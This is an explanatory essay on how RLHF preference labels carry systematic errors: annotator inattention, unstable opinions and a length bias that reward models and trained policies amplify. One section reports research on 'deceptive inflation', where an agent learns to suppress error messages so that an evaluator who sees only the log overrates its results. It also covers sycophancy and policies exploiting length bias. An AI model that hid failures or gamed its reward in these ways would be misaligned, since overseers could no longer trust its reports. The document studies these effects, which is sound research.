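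Written criteria can also help. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that they raised language-model judges' agreement with human preferences at every model size. The two results are compatible, because a judge given a list of criteria can do better than one with no guidance and still do worse than a model trained on a very large number of real choices.

### Paid labels may contain less

Annotators are paid to compare answers they would never have looked for, often in a minute or two, so their labels may reflect less than readers' votes do the tastes that people cannot put into words. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven feedback datasets for features that can be described in words and found that a small number accounted for most of the signal. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, put the number at five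 to ten concepts for six datasets. One example was an answer in several paragraphs with headers.

If that holds generally, qualities that annotators can't put into words are a minor part of what reward models miss in ordinary preference data. Qualities that the labels don't reflect at all would be a larger part.

### Opinions made up on the spot

So far we have assumed that annotators have a preference, even if it rests on incomplete information. In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption is often false. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political questions at different times. Some had no opinion but answered anyway, and researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. Later work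 described *constructed preferences*, which people form when asked from whatever considerations come to mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM, where some participants had rated the same answer to the same message more than once. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and later as evasive. Of 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, they classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

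These figures come from ratings selected for being inconsistent, so they don't show how common either problem is. A person's rating can also shift without changing which of two answers they would choose. The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that unstable opinions don't necessarily cancel out over many labels. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful various prompts were, and the less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, so their instability went along with a lean in one direction. The case for averaging over many labels is stronger for constructed preferences. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and the researchers agree that training on it can be reasonable.

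An annotator who can't tell which of two paragraphs has the right date still has to choose between them, and will base the choice on what they can see, such as detail, fluency or length. The label then reflects those features. If the annotator picks the paragraph with the wrong date, a consistency check won't expose the error, because the same person would probably pick it again a month later.

When people can't put a quality into words, it is hard to tell a real preference from an invented one, and asking for reasons doesn't settle it. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of answers and explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly replaced the chosen answer with the rejected one, and participants did not report 91% of these swaps. One participant praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. Participants may have missed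 some swaps because they had forgotten the other answer, which was no longer on the screen. A few explanations fit the original choice, as if the person remembered what they had liked without noticing the switch.

Repeated choices are better evidence of a real preference than explanations are. If people keep picking the elegant proof on different days, and others independently do the same, the preference is probably real even if none of them can explain it. The full model's success at predicting votes on stories it hadn't seen is evidence of this kind, since individual readers' whims would mostly cancel out. But a habit that many readers share, such as favouring longer stories, would also make votes predictable.

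## Why more labels do not correct a systematic error

Collecting more labels cancels out random mistakes, but not mistakes that depend on something in the answers, such as length. For those, more labels only make the estimate of the error more precise.

### When the annotator usually misses the mistake

Suppose every pair contains one correct answer and one with a factual mistake, and one of the two is longer. The annotator has a 15% chance of noticing the mistake. If they notice it, they pick the correct answer 95% of the time. If they miss it, they pick the longer answer 60% of the time.

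These numbers are invented but plausible, given how many errors the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed and how often people chose the longer answer in Chatbot Arena and PRISM.

The correct answer then wins this often:

when it is shorter: 0.15 · 0.95 + 0.85 · 0.40 = 48.25%

when it is longer: 0.15 · 0.95 + 0.85 · 0.60 = 65.25%

Now fit a Bradley–Terry model in which an answer earns w₁ points for being correct and w₂ for being long. The two win rates give two equations:

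w₁ − w₂ = ln(0.4825 / 0.5175) = −0.07

w₁ + w₂ = ln(0.6525 / 0.3475) = 0.63

The fitted model gives correctness a weight of 0.28 and length a weight of 0.35, so it scores a long wrong answer above a short correct one, even though the annotator nearly always picks the correct answer after noticing the mistake. If the annotator always noticed the mistake, the weights would be 2.94 for correctness and 0 for length.

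The order reverses when the noticing rate falls below about 18%, where a short correct answer starts to lose more often than it wins. Above that rate the order is right, but the weights can still be badly wrong. At a noticing rate of 25%, correctness gets a weight of 0.47, about a sixth of what it should be.

When the correct answer in a pair is shorter, more labels make the majority more likely to choose the wrong one. If 100 such annotators each judge the pair, the correct answer has about a 36% chance of winning the majority. The chance falls to 13% with 1,000 annotators and to less than one in 4,000 with 10,000. Having five annotators vote on each pair and training on the result doesn't help either, because it roughly doubles both weights, to 0.53 for correctness and 0.67 for length.

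Testing the reward model on fresh labels from the same annotators won't expose the problem. On pairs where the correct answer is shorter, a model that prefers the wrong answer agrees with 51.75% of the labels and one that prefers the correct answer agrees with 48.25%, so the better model would score slightly lower.

### When the mistakes are random

By contrast, if an annotator always notices the mistake but a faulty database flips 20% of the labels at random, the correct answer is preferred in 0.8 · 0.95 + 0.2 · 0.05 = 77% of labels, whether it is long or short. The weight on correctness shrinks from 2.94 to about 1.21, and the weight on length stays at 0. With only eleven labels per pair, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

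In general, if q is the chance that the correct answer wins and the database flips a share ε of the labels, the new chance is

q′ = ½ + (1 − 2ε) · (q − ½)

As long as ε is below one half, q′ stays on the same side of one half as q. The flips pull every preference towards indifference but reverse none of them. The inattentive annotator's win rate has a different form:

q = m · 0.95 + (1 − m) · h

Here m is the noticing rate and h is the chance that the annotator's habit favours the correct answer. Since h is 0.40 for short correct answers, q can fall below one half, and averaging more labels will not raise it.

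Theory puts a price on random flips. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analysed a method that trains the policy directly on preference labels and corrects for flips. Under their assumptions, the gap between the trained policy and the best one shrinks in proportion to

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) · √(d / n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplies the gap by 1.67, and collecting about 2.8 times as many labels makes up for it.

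Reward models also tolerate random flips well in experiments. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of several sizes on the altered data. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as the formula for q′ implies.

Wu found much the same with the HH-RLHF comparisons, where flipping 10% of the labels reduced a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% of the labels flipped at random, the small model disagreed with the one trained on the original labels about 20% of test pairs. When Wu instead flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, disagreement rose to 40%. These score-based flips depend on the answers, so they are not random error in the sense used here, even though the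 error rate is the same.

Length can still affect a trained network's scores, despite the result that its effect stays at 0. In Wu's models, random label flips strengthened the correlation between length and score.

### What unlimited labels would teach

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues worked out what a reward model learns when labels are unlimited. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), they assume that an annotator has an implicit preference distribution p\*, which gives each answer a share of the annotator's favour, and chooses between two answers in proportion to their shares. This is the Bradley–Terry model in another form. They prove that the best-fitting reward r then satisfies

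e^r(x) ∝ p\*(x)

With enough data, the reward model recovers the annotator's preferences. An answer's factual correctness affects the reward only to the extent that it affects those preferences.

The result holds only if the annotator behaves as the formula assumes, and Dumoulin and colleagues show what can happen when that assumption fails. In one simulation, one annotator likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee, and the data don't record who made which choice. A model trained as if there were a single annotator learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them wants. When they repeated this with text, one simulated annotator liked short sentences and the other liked long ones, and the trained model produced many medium-length sentences. Neither annotator made a mistake, so neither more labels nor more accurate ones would have helped.

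Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition for a reward model to favour one kind of answer over another. They study answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief and answers that correct it. Their measure of the annotators' bias is

B = average of ln( P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins) )

taken over pairs with one answer of each kind. If the annotators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited, agreeing answers get the higher average score exactly when B is positive. The mathematics doesn't depend on what the two groups are. With long wrong answers in one group and short correct ones in the other, the worked example gives B = 0.07.

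Because B averages log odds, a few obvious mistakes can outweigh many hidden ones. Suppose annotators prefer the wrong answer 55% of the time in each of nine pairs, but only 5% of the time in a tenth, where the mistake is obvious. B is then about −0.11, so correct answers score higher on average. The wrong answers in the first nine pairs may still outscore the correct answers they were paired with.

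Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a shared bias can survive averaging even if annotators don't influence one another. Correlation between annotators also makes the average less precise than it would be with the same number of independent labels.

### Close differences and hidden differences

When annotators split evenly between two answers, the Bradley–Terry model gives the answers equal scores. They may indeed be about equally good, in which case Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, calls the comparison "hard because close". But one may also be much better in a way that few people notice, which makes the comparison "hard because hidden". Xing separates the two cases with this model:

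log odds of choosing A over B = η + β · Δ

Δ is the true difference in quality, meaning how much better A is by the intended standard once someone has considered everything relevant. The *attention multiplier* β ≥ 0 is how strongly that difference affects the annotator's choice. The default tendency η covers whatever else sways the annotator, such as the order or format of the answers. β and η can vary from pair to pair.

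If labelers have no default tendency, their labels split about evenly both when the comparison is close (Δ is near zero) and when the difference is large but hidden from them (Δ is large but β is near zero).

Xing motivates the formula with rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the cost of the information it requires. In that theory, β is 1 divided by the cost of information, so a difference that takes more effort to find has less influence on the choice. Xing says the theory does not fully imply the formula.

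In the worked example, the true difference is 2.94 in favour of the correct answer. The attention multiplier is 0.28 / 2.94, or about 0.095, and the default tendency is 0.35 in favour of the longer answer. The multiplier rises and falls with the noticing rate but isn't equal to it.

Two scores per pair can reproduce this annotator's choices exactly, so the quality of the fit doesn't reveal the problem. Xing proves more generally that a Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly if attention is constant and the default tendency works like a score of its own, as a steady preference for concise answers or familiar formats would. The model's scores are then the sum of quality and this preference, so they rank the worse answer higher wherever the preference for it outweighs the difference in quality.

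### Right majorities and a wrong ranking

Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even without a default tendency. Xing's example has three answers, A, B and C, with true qualities of 2, 1 and 0. The table uses one set of values that fits the example, and its last column comes from solving for the best-fitting scores.

| Comparison | True difference | Attention multiplier | Log odds | Better answer wins | Fitted model predicts |
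|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The majority is right in all three comparisons. But if annotators see each pair equally often, the fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first.

With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their total wins, so it can rank answer B above answer A even when A wins most of their direct comparisons. For example, A might win 60% of its comparisons with both B and C, while B beats C so often that B has more wins overall. This could happen if B and C are nearly identical apart from one conspicuous flaw in C, while A is organised differently and is harder to compare with either.

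The fitted ranking also depends on which pairs the developers show labelers. Collecting many more comparisons of A with B would eventually put A first, but the developers would know to do that only if they already suspected the problem.

### What the labels cannot settle

It might seem that a more flexible model could estimate quality, attention and default tendencies together. Xing proves that labels alone can't separate them. Take any set of qualities and any attention multipliers, however absurd, and set the default tendency for each pair to

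η = observed log odds − β · Δ

The formula then reproduces the observed choices exactly. Restricting the default tendencies rules out some explanations, but even if all the tendencies are zero, any ranking that agrees with the majorities fits the data with suitable multipliers.

In the worked example, short correct answers win 48.25% of the time. One explanation is that correctness matters a great deal, but few annotators notice it and annotators tend to choose longer answers out of habit. Another is that annotators notice everything and think the extra detail slightly outweighs the mistake. Both would produce the same labels, so neither a larger network nor more data can show which is right. A prior (an assumption about which rewards are likely) can favour one explanation, but the labels will never correct the prior if it is wrong.

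This limits methods that try to detect flipped labels from the data. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a flip as depending on features of the answers, including length, rather than as constant. The learned model clearly separated flipped from unflipped labels, which the researchers could check against the true flipping probabilities. Ordinary preference data don't include these probabilities, so a model of this kind must rely on its assumptions about which preferences for length are mistakes.

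More labels do help with low attention if the default tendency is zero or known. Suppose the true difference has size δ and we want to find out which answer is better, with at most a chance α of getting it wrong. Xing shows that the number of independent labels must be at least

n ≥ 4 · (1 − 2α)² / (β² · δ²)

Halving attention therefore quadruples the number of labels needed. With the values from the worked example and α = 5%, each pair needs at least 42 labels, whereas one label would be enough from an annotator who always notices. If β is zero, no number of labels is enough. The bound assumes that we can subtract the habit of choosing longer answers. If we can't, the extra labels lead to the wrong answer, as we saw with the growing majorities.

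The same reasoning undermines the common rule of next labeling the pairs that split annotators evenly, which are the most informative pairs under the Bradley–Terry model. In Xing's model, the information that one label carries about the true difference is proportional to β². At a multiplier of 0.095, a label on an evenly split pair carries less than a hundredth of the information it would carry with full attention. A developer who spends the budget on these pairs may be buying labels that are nearly random.

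### Looking for uneven attention in real votes

In a Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of A over B plus those of B over C must equal those of A over C. We can check this without knowing the answers' true qualities. The three-answer example fails the check, because 0.4 + 2.0 is 2.4, not 0.4. Xing proves that a single set of scores can reproduce all the log odds only if the log odds add up in this way around every loop of comparisons.

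Xing looked for such mismatches in Chatbot Arena votes. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 language models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds (measured by their weighted squares) didn't fit any set of scores. In simulated votes that followed a Bradley–Terry model, sampling noise produced an average of 2.5%, and only 0.8% of the simulations reached 4.2%.

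The mismatch is real but small, and uneven attention is only one possible cause. The votes compared whole language models and came from many people asking different questions. If programmers prefer one model and poets another, pooling their votes can create loops even when everyone reads carefully. Xing acknowledges this and also reports that the result weakens (p = 0.06) when ties count as half a win for each side.

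The breakdown by topic is inconclusive. The excess was largest for coding, where checking an answer takes effort, but that result could be due to chance (p = 0.088). Mathematics showed no excess, although mistakes there can be just as hard to spot. The test also can't detect the bias in the worked example, because a steady preference for length creates no loops.

Xing suggests recording how long annotators take, since response times may help to distinguish small differences from hidden ones. The evidence comes from a perceptual experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was nearer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally near and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times gave a little information about the size of the difference, whereas the choices alone gave almost none.

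This probably would not carry over to factual mistakes. Everyone in the experiment was looking at the angles, so hesitation meant that the angles were hard to tell apart. An annotator who never thinks to question a date may choose the longer answer quickly and confidently. The experiment does show that people can differ greatly at the same task, since the most sensitive participant responded to a given difference six times as strongly as the least sensitive.

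### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Xing's annotators could find the hidden difference with enough effort. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider evaluators who can't, because they see only part of what an AI system did. Such an evaluator forms beliefs about the rest and compares outcomes by their expected value:

log odds of preferring a over b = k · (expected value given what a looks like − expected value given what b looks like)

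where k is a positive constant. This evaluator is more rational than any real annotator, and still the training goes wrong. If developers ignore the limited view and train as usual, then even with unlimited comparisons the best policy by the learned reward is the one whose behaviour looks best to the evaluator.

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a second program, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failed installation or never tried to install it. If the evaluator rarely suspects a hidden failure, the learned reward is highest for a policy that hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, a term that doesn't require the agent to intend anything. It means that the policy makes the evaluator overestimate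 its results by more than the truly best policy would, and therefore looks better than that policy.

In another example, the evaluator is too suspicious. A successful installation leaves no message in the log by default, and the evaluator takes this silence as a sign that the agent skipped the step. The agent can switch on detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked but produces a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator is suspicious enough, the learned reward is higher for the long log. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, which means giving up some true reward to correct the evaluator's low opinion. They prove that, when what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, a policy that is best by the learned reward but not by the true one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

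Judging from the detailed log, readers may also prefer longer answers because they take length as evidence of correctness. A reader who can't check a bare date may trust it more when it comes with the bakery, the wind and the timber houses, even without enjoying the extra reading. But length is poor evidence if a model can produce the detail as easily for a wrong date as for a right one.

Lang and colleagues find that developers who perfectly understand an evaluator's limited view can sometimes correct for it. In the logging example, the evaluator's choices contain enough information to recover the true values. In the example with hidden errors they don't, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The choices therefore reveal only an average value for the two cases. A reward that puts an enormous value on success with suppressed errors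 fits the choices as well as the true reward does.

They tested the correction on four versions of these examples, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary training failed to find the best policy in any version, while the corrected training found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the evaluator's choices would leave the reward ambiguous.

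### How much a better model of the annotator helps

Nobody will know an annotator's beliefs and habits exactly, so it matters whether an approximate model of them is good enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this question for demonstrations, where a system infers a reward from what people do rather than from which of two answers they prefer.

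They begin with a discouraging theorem. When actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of the human can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But the proof uses a contrived human whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data. Under milder conditions they prove a reassuring bound:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) · average divergence between the real and the assumed human

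The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions over actions. The constant c comes from assuming strong log-concavity, which roughly means that once a rising reward has made an action less likely, raising the reward further can't make that action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this assumption, but the biases they simulated behaved as the bound predicts.

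Their experiments used small grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. For one test they collected demonstrations from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The error in the inferred reward fell as the researchers changed their model of the human from a near-perfect player to one more like these people.

The bound also assumes that the data would identify the true reward if the model of the human were right. Xing shows that when attention and default tendencies are unknown, identifying the true reward requires information beyond preference labels, so the bound doesn't directly apply in that case.

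In the worked example, suppose a developer knows that annotators who miss the mistake pick the longer answer 60% of the time, but has to guess how often annotators notice the mistake. The developer can subtract the estimated effect of the inattentive choices and fit the weights to what remains.

| Assumed noticing rate | Weight on correctness | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary training) | 0.28 | 0.35 |
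| 30% | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 1.65 | 0.18 |
| 15% (true rate) | 2.94 | 0 |
| 14% | 4.09 | −0.43 |

As the assumed rate falls towards the true one, both weights improve, in line with Hong and colleagues' message. Even a guess of 30%, twice the true rate, gives correctness a much larger weight than length. Guessing too low is riskier. At 14% the corrected reward already penalises length, and at 13% the calculation implies that attentive annotators pick the short correct answer more than 100% of the time. A developer could estimate the rate by planting known mistakes in a sample of pairs, but mistakes in that sample would have to be about as hard to notice as those in the rest of the data.

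## How a slight preference for length in the labels grows in training

In Chatbot Arena and PRISM, people chose the longer answer about 57% of the time. A reward model that reproduced this tendency exactly would give length only a small bonus. Yet language models often write much longer answers after training on rewards learned from such preferences. Early papers on RLHF reported this growth but mostly dismissed it as a side effect of the reinforcement learning algorithm. Singhal and colleagues traced it mainly to the reward model in *A Long Way to Go*.

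A slight preference for length could grow while developers fit the reward model, if the model relies on length more than the labels justify. It could also grow while they train the policy, because training for the highest score may lengthen responses even if the reward model gives only a small bonus for length.

### Three datasets and their reward models

Singhal and colleagues used three sets of labelled pairs. WebGPT, the only one with comparisons by human annotators, has 19,600 pairs of long answers to open-ended questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the chosen one. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies with synthetic labels. A language model wrote both replies in each pair. For one of them it was instructed, for example, to be unhelpful, and that reply counts as the rejected one.

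The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from the language model LLaMA-7B. For each of many questions, they sampled eight answers and calculated the correlation between length and score, then averaged the correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score rises in a straight line with length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Human comparisons | Upvotes | Synthetic |
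| Length-heuristic accuracy | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

WebGPT has the weakest preference for length in its labels and the strongest correlation in its reward model.

Length-heuristic accuracy, however, measures how well length predicts the labels, while the correlation measures how closely the scores follow length. If a network could detect only length, its best-fitting bonus for the longer answer on WebGPT would be just ln(0.557 / 0.443), or 0.23, but its scores would depend entirely on length. A high correlation can therefore come from a small bonus if the reward model has learned little besides length. This may well have happened on WebGPT, where the reward model was only six percentage points more accurate than always choosing the longer answer.

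The same caution applies to later comparisons between reward models and people. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of preference models trained on large amounts of data, found that the models' predictions correlated more strongly with stylistic features than people's choices did, and concluded that the models relied too much on style. But individual choices contain a lot of chance variation that a model's predictions leave out, so the predictions would correlate more strongly with style even if the model gave style exactly the weight the labels justify. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with people on pairs that differed in a chosen feature, such as length or list formatting. It warns only that models may amplify subtle patterns in their training data.

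### Which pairs the reward model learns

To find out how the preference for length arises, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes over the data and followed each pair of answers. After each pass from the second onward, they recorded

confidence = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

and then averaged the values for each pair. A large positive average means that the model confidently agreed with the label, and a large negative one means that it confidently disagreed.

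Most averages were close to zero. Even after several passes, the models barely distinguished the chosen answer from the rejected one in most pairs.

The researchers then grouped the pairs by confidence and found that length-heuristic accuracy rose steadily with it. The chosen answer was usually longer when the model was confidently right, and the rejected answer was usually longer when it was confidently wrong. In most of its confident errors, then, the model preferred the longer answer even though the label favored the shorter one.

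Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer won, has too much influence on training. The pattern doesn't prove this, because any model whose scores follow length would produce it, whichever pairs it learned from. They also retrained the models on about half the data, keeping pairs they describe as low-confidence. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD.

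This result fits better with another of their suggestions, that reward models develop a strong length bias because they fail to find clear patterns in most of the data. Using a larger network, a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, made the reward models only slightly more accurate.

### Why a network may prefer the easier feature

A network may rely on length even when another feature predicts the labels better. Researchers call this *shortcut learning* and have studied it mostly with images and artificial data.

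*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an extreme case. Networks were trained on data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which could predict the label perfectly by itself. After training, scrambling all 249 complex features made no difference to performance, whereas scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports that networks trained on images also prefer some cues to others that are equally reliable, such as colour to orientation. Its explanation is that far more settings of a network's weights correspond to simple rules than to complex ones, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple rule.

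Length is harder to explain because it predicts preference labels poorly. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the label) from its *availability* (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They built artificial datasets with two features, one that predicted the label 90% of the time and another that was less reliable but had a stronger signal in the input.

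The less reliable feature still carries information, so even the statistically best classifier would make some use of it. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on it than that classifier would. Networks preferred the less reliable feature when its signal was strong enough. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more. When tested on images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard image network favoured the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable guide.

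Length is highly available in a similar sense. The answers in every pair differ in length, and the same adjustment to the network's weights can reward the longer one whether the question is about history or cooking. Knowing the year of the Great Fire helps only with pairs about the fire. If developers train on the data only once, the network may see very few of those pairs, while every pair in which the longer answer was preferred strengthens the reward for length.

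Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, express the trade-off as a problem of data compression. The best rule minimises

total cost = bits needed to describe the rule + bits needed to describe the labels once the rule is known

Suppose a rule based on length takes 10 bits to describe and predicts 55.7% of labels, while a rule based on content takes 5,000 bits and predicts 70%. Compared with guessing, the length rule saves about 0.009 bits per label and the content rule about 0.119. The length rule gives the shortest total description of the rule and the labels for datasets of roughly 1,000 to 46,000 labels, and the content rule does for larger ones. The figures of 10 and 5,000 bits are invented, but the example shows how a much less accurate rule can be the better choice for a dataset the size of WebGPT.

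Marty and colleagues found that neural networks' choice of features followed the same course on a partly artificial benchmark. More data can therefore rule out a crude shortcut, but it can also lead a network to learn complex cues that are unreliable elsewhere. The results in *WorldPM* fit the first effect. Its preference models relied heavily on style early in training, but less so as the models and the training data grew.

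More labels can thus help a network find a subtle feature that annotators responded to, though not one that they missed.

The experiments on artificial features are only partly comparable to reward models, because a reward model starts as a language model already trained on a great deal of text about history. It may need to learn only to use the facts from that training, which should take fewer labels than learning them from scratch, but none of the experiments measures how many fewer.

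### Balancing the labels

If the length preference came only from the labels, removing it from the labels should also remove it from the reward model. Singhal and colleagues tried this by discarding pairs until, for each difference in length, the longer answer was chosen as often as the shorter one. For example, they kept as many pairs in which the chosen answer was 20 tokens (words or parts of words) longer as pairs in which it was 20 tokens shorter. In the balanced data, length no longer predicts which answer won.

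| Reward model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original labels | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced labels | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation with length, original | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with length, balanced | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance, so it had learned very little apart from length. On Stack, the correlation also disappeared, but the model still predicted many labels correctly. A policy trained with the balanced Stack model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the model it started from, and won 57% of comparisons against the policy trained in the usual way.

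On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that length bias can be hard to eliminate even with balanced data. The reward model may instead have learned something that tends to come with length in the sampled answers, such as the tone of a helpful reply, and a correlation can't show which explanation is right.

Another change to the data worked better in some ways, though the researchers hadn't designed it to target length. They paired a rejected answer with an answer to a different question, and labelled the rejected answer as the winner because it was at least on topic. Adding such pairs reduced the correlation with length to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. This makes sense if length dominates the scores partly because the network has found few other features. Relevance is easy to learn and gives the scores something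 else to depend on.

Results were less consistent for the policies trained on these reward models. On WebGPT, answers averaged 139 tokens, compared with 230 after ordinary training, and simulated judges found them about equally good. On RLCD, answers were longer than after ordinary training, and the simulated judges found them worse.

### From a small bonus to a much longer answer

Training the policy can magnify a length bonus even if the reward model has learned the labels perfectly. Recall that the policy maximises its reward minus a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from the model it started as. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from a known formula for the best possible policy under this objective:

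π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / λ)

Here π₀ is the starting model and r(x, y) is the score of answer y to question x. For a long and a short answer to the same question, the formula gives

new odds of long over short = old odds · e^((r(long) − r(short)) / λ)

If length were the only feature, a bonus of 0.23 would fit the WebGPT labels. With the standard λ of 0.04 in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, this bonus gives an exponent of about 5.7, which multiplies the odds of the long answer by about 300. If the starting model wrote the long answer 10% of the time, the best policy would write it 97% of the time. Singhal and colleagues also tried a λ of 0.12, which would multiply the odds by about seven and raise the 10% to 43%.

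The labels in this example favour the longer answer only 56% of the time. The policy favours it far more often because it is trained to increase its score, not to match how often people chose each kind of answer. The exponential also magnifies every other difference in score, so the policy would strongly favour a short correct answer if the reward model gave correctness a larger bonus than length.

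In practice, training doesn't reach this optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that three common training methods gained much less reward than is theoretically possible at the same distance from the starting model. The formula therefore shows which way training pushes the policy but doesn't predict the final length.

Singhal and colleagues trained their policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Answers became longer on all three datasets. To find out how much of the increase in reward came from length, they sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band:

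share not due to length = average gain within length bands / overall gain

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Overall gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of the gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, answers of a given length scored hardly any better than before. Almost all the improvement came from writing longer answers.

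The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because it is based on the few answers from before and after training that had similar lengths. With the stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, more answers had similar lengths and the share was 15%. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already so long that a length limit left them little room to grow.

The calculation also counts the benefit of any content that takes extra words as an effect of length. If a policy adds a useful explanation that moves the answer into a longer band, the whole gain is attributed to length. The 2% figure therefore doesn't mean that the other 98% came from padding.

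One sample answer shows that the changes can be mixed. On a multiple-choice question about which mixture a strong magnet would separate, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups before training. After training, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but it also discussed each of the other options and wrongly attributed the separation to a magnetic force between the two metals.

### Testing whether the algorithm is to blame

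Changes to the reinforcement learning step reduced the growth in answer length but didn't stop it. Singhal and colleagues strengthened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, rescaled the rewards, left out very long answers and subtracted points for length. In every run where the reward rose, the answers were still longer than before training, and the final reward was lower than with ordinary PPO. Several runs with a length penalty or a cut-off failed to increase the reward.

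Other experiments suggest that PPO is not the main cause. Answers also grew longer on all three datasets under direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. On WebGPT, they grew from 100 to 164 tokens.

The researchers also trained a reward model on harmlessness labels. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, probably because short refusals are often harmless, and PPO with this reward didn't lengthen answers. If PPO lengthened answers regardless of the reward, it should have done so here too.

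### A reward for length alone

The most striking experiment in *A Long Way to Go* replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

The reward is highest when the answer reaches the target length, which the researchers set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They kept the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. For comparison, they sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest.

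The table shows how often each method's answers beat ordinary answers from the starting model.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward nearly matched the learned one on WebGPT and did slightly better on the other two datasets. With 500 questions per dataset, a win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so all three differences could be due to chance.

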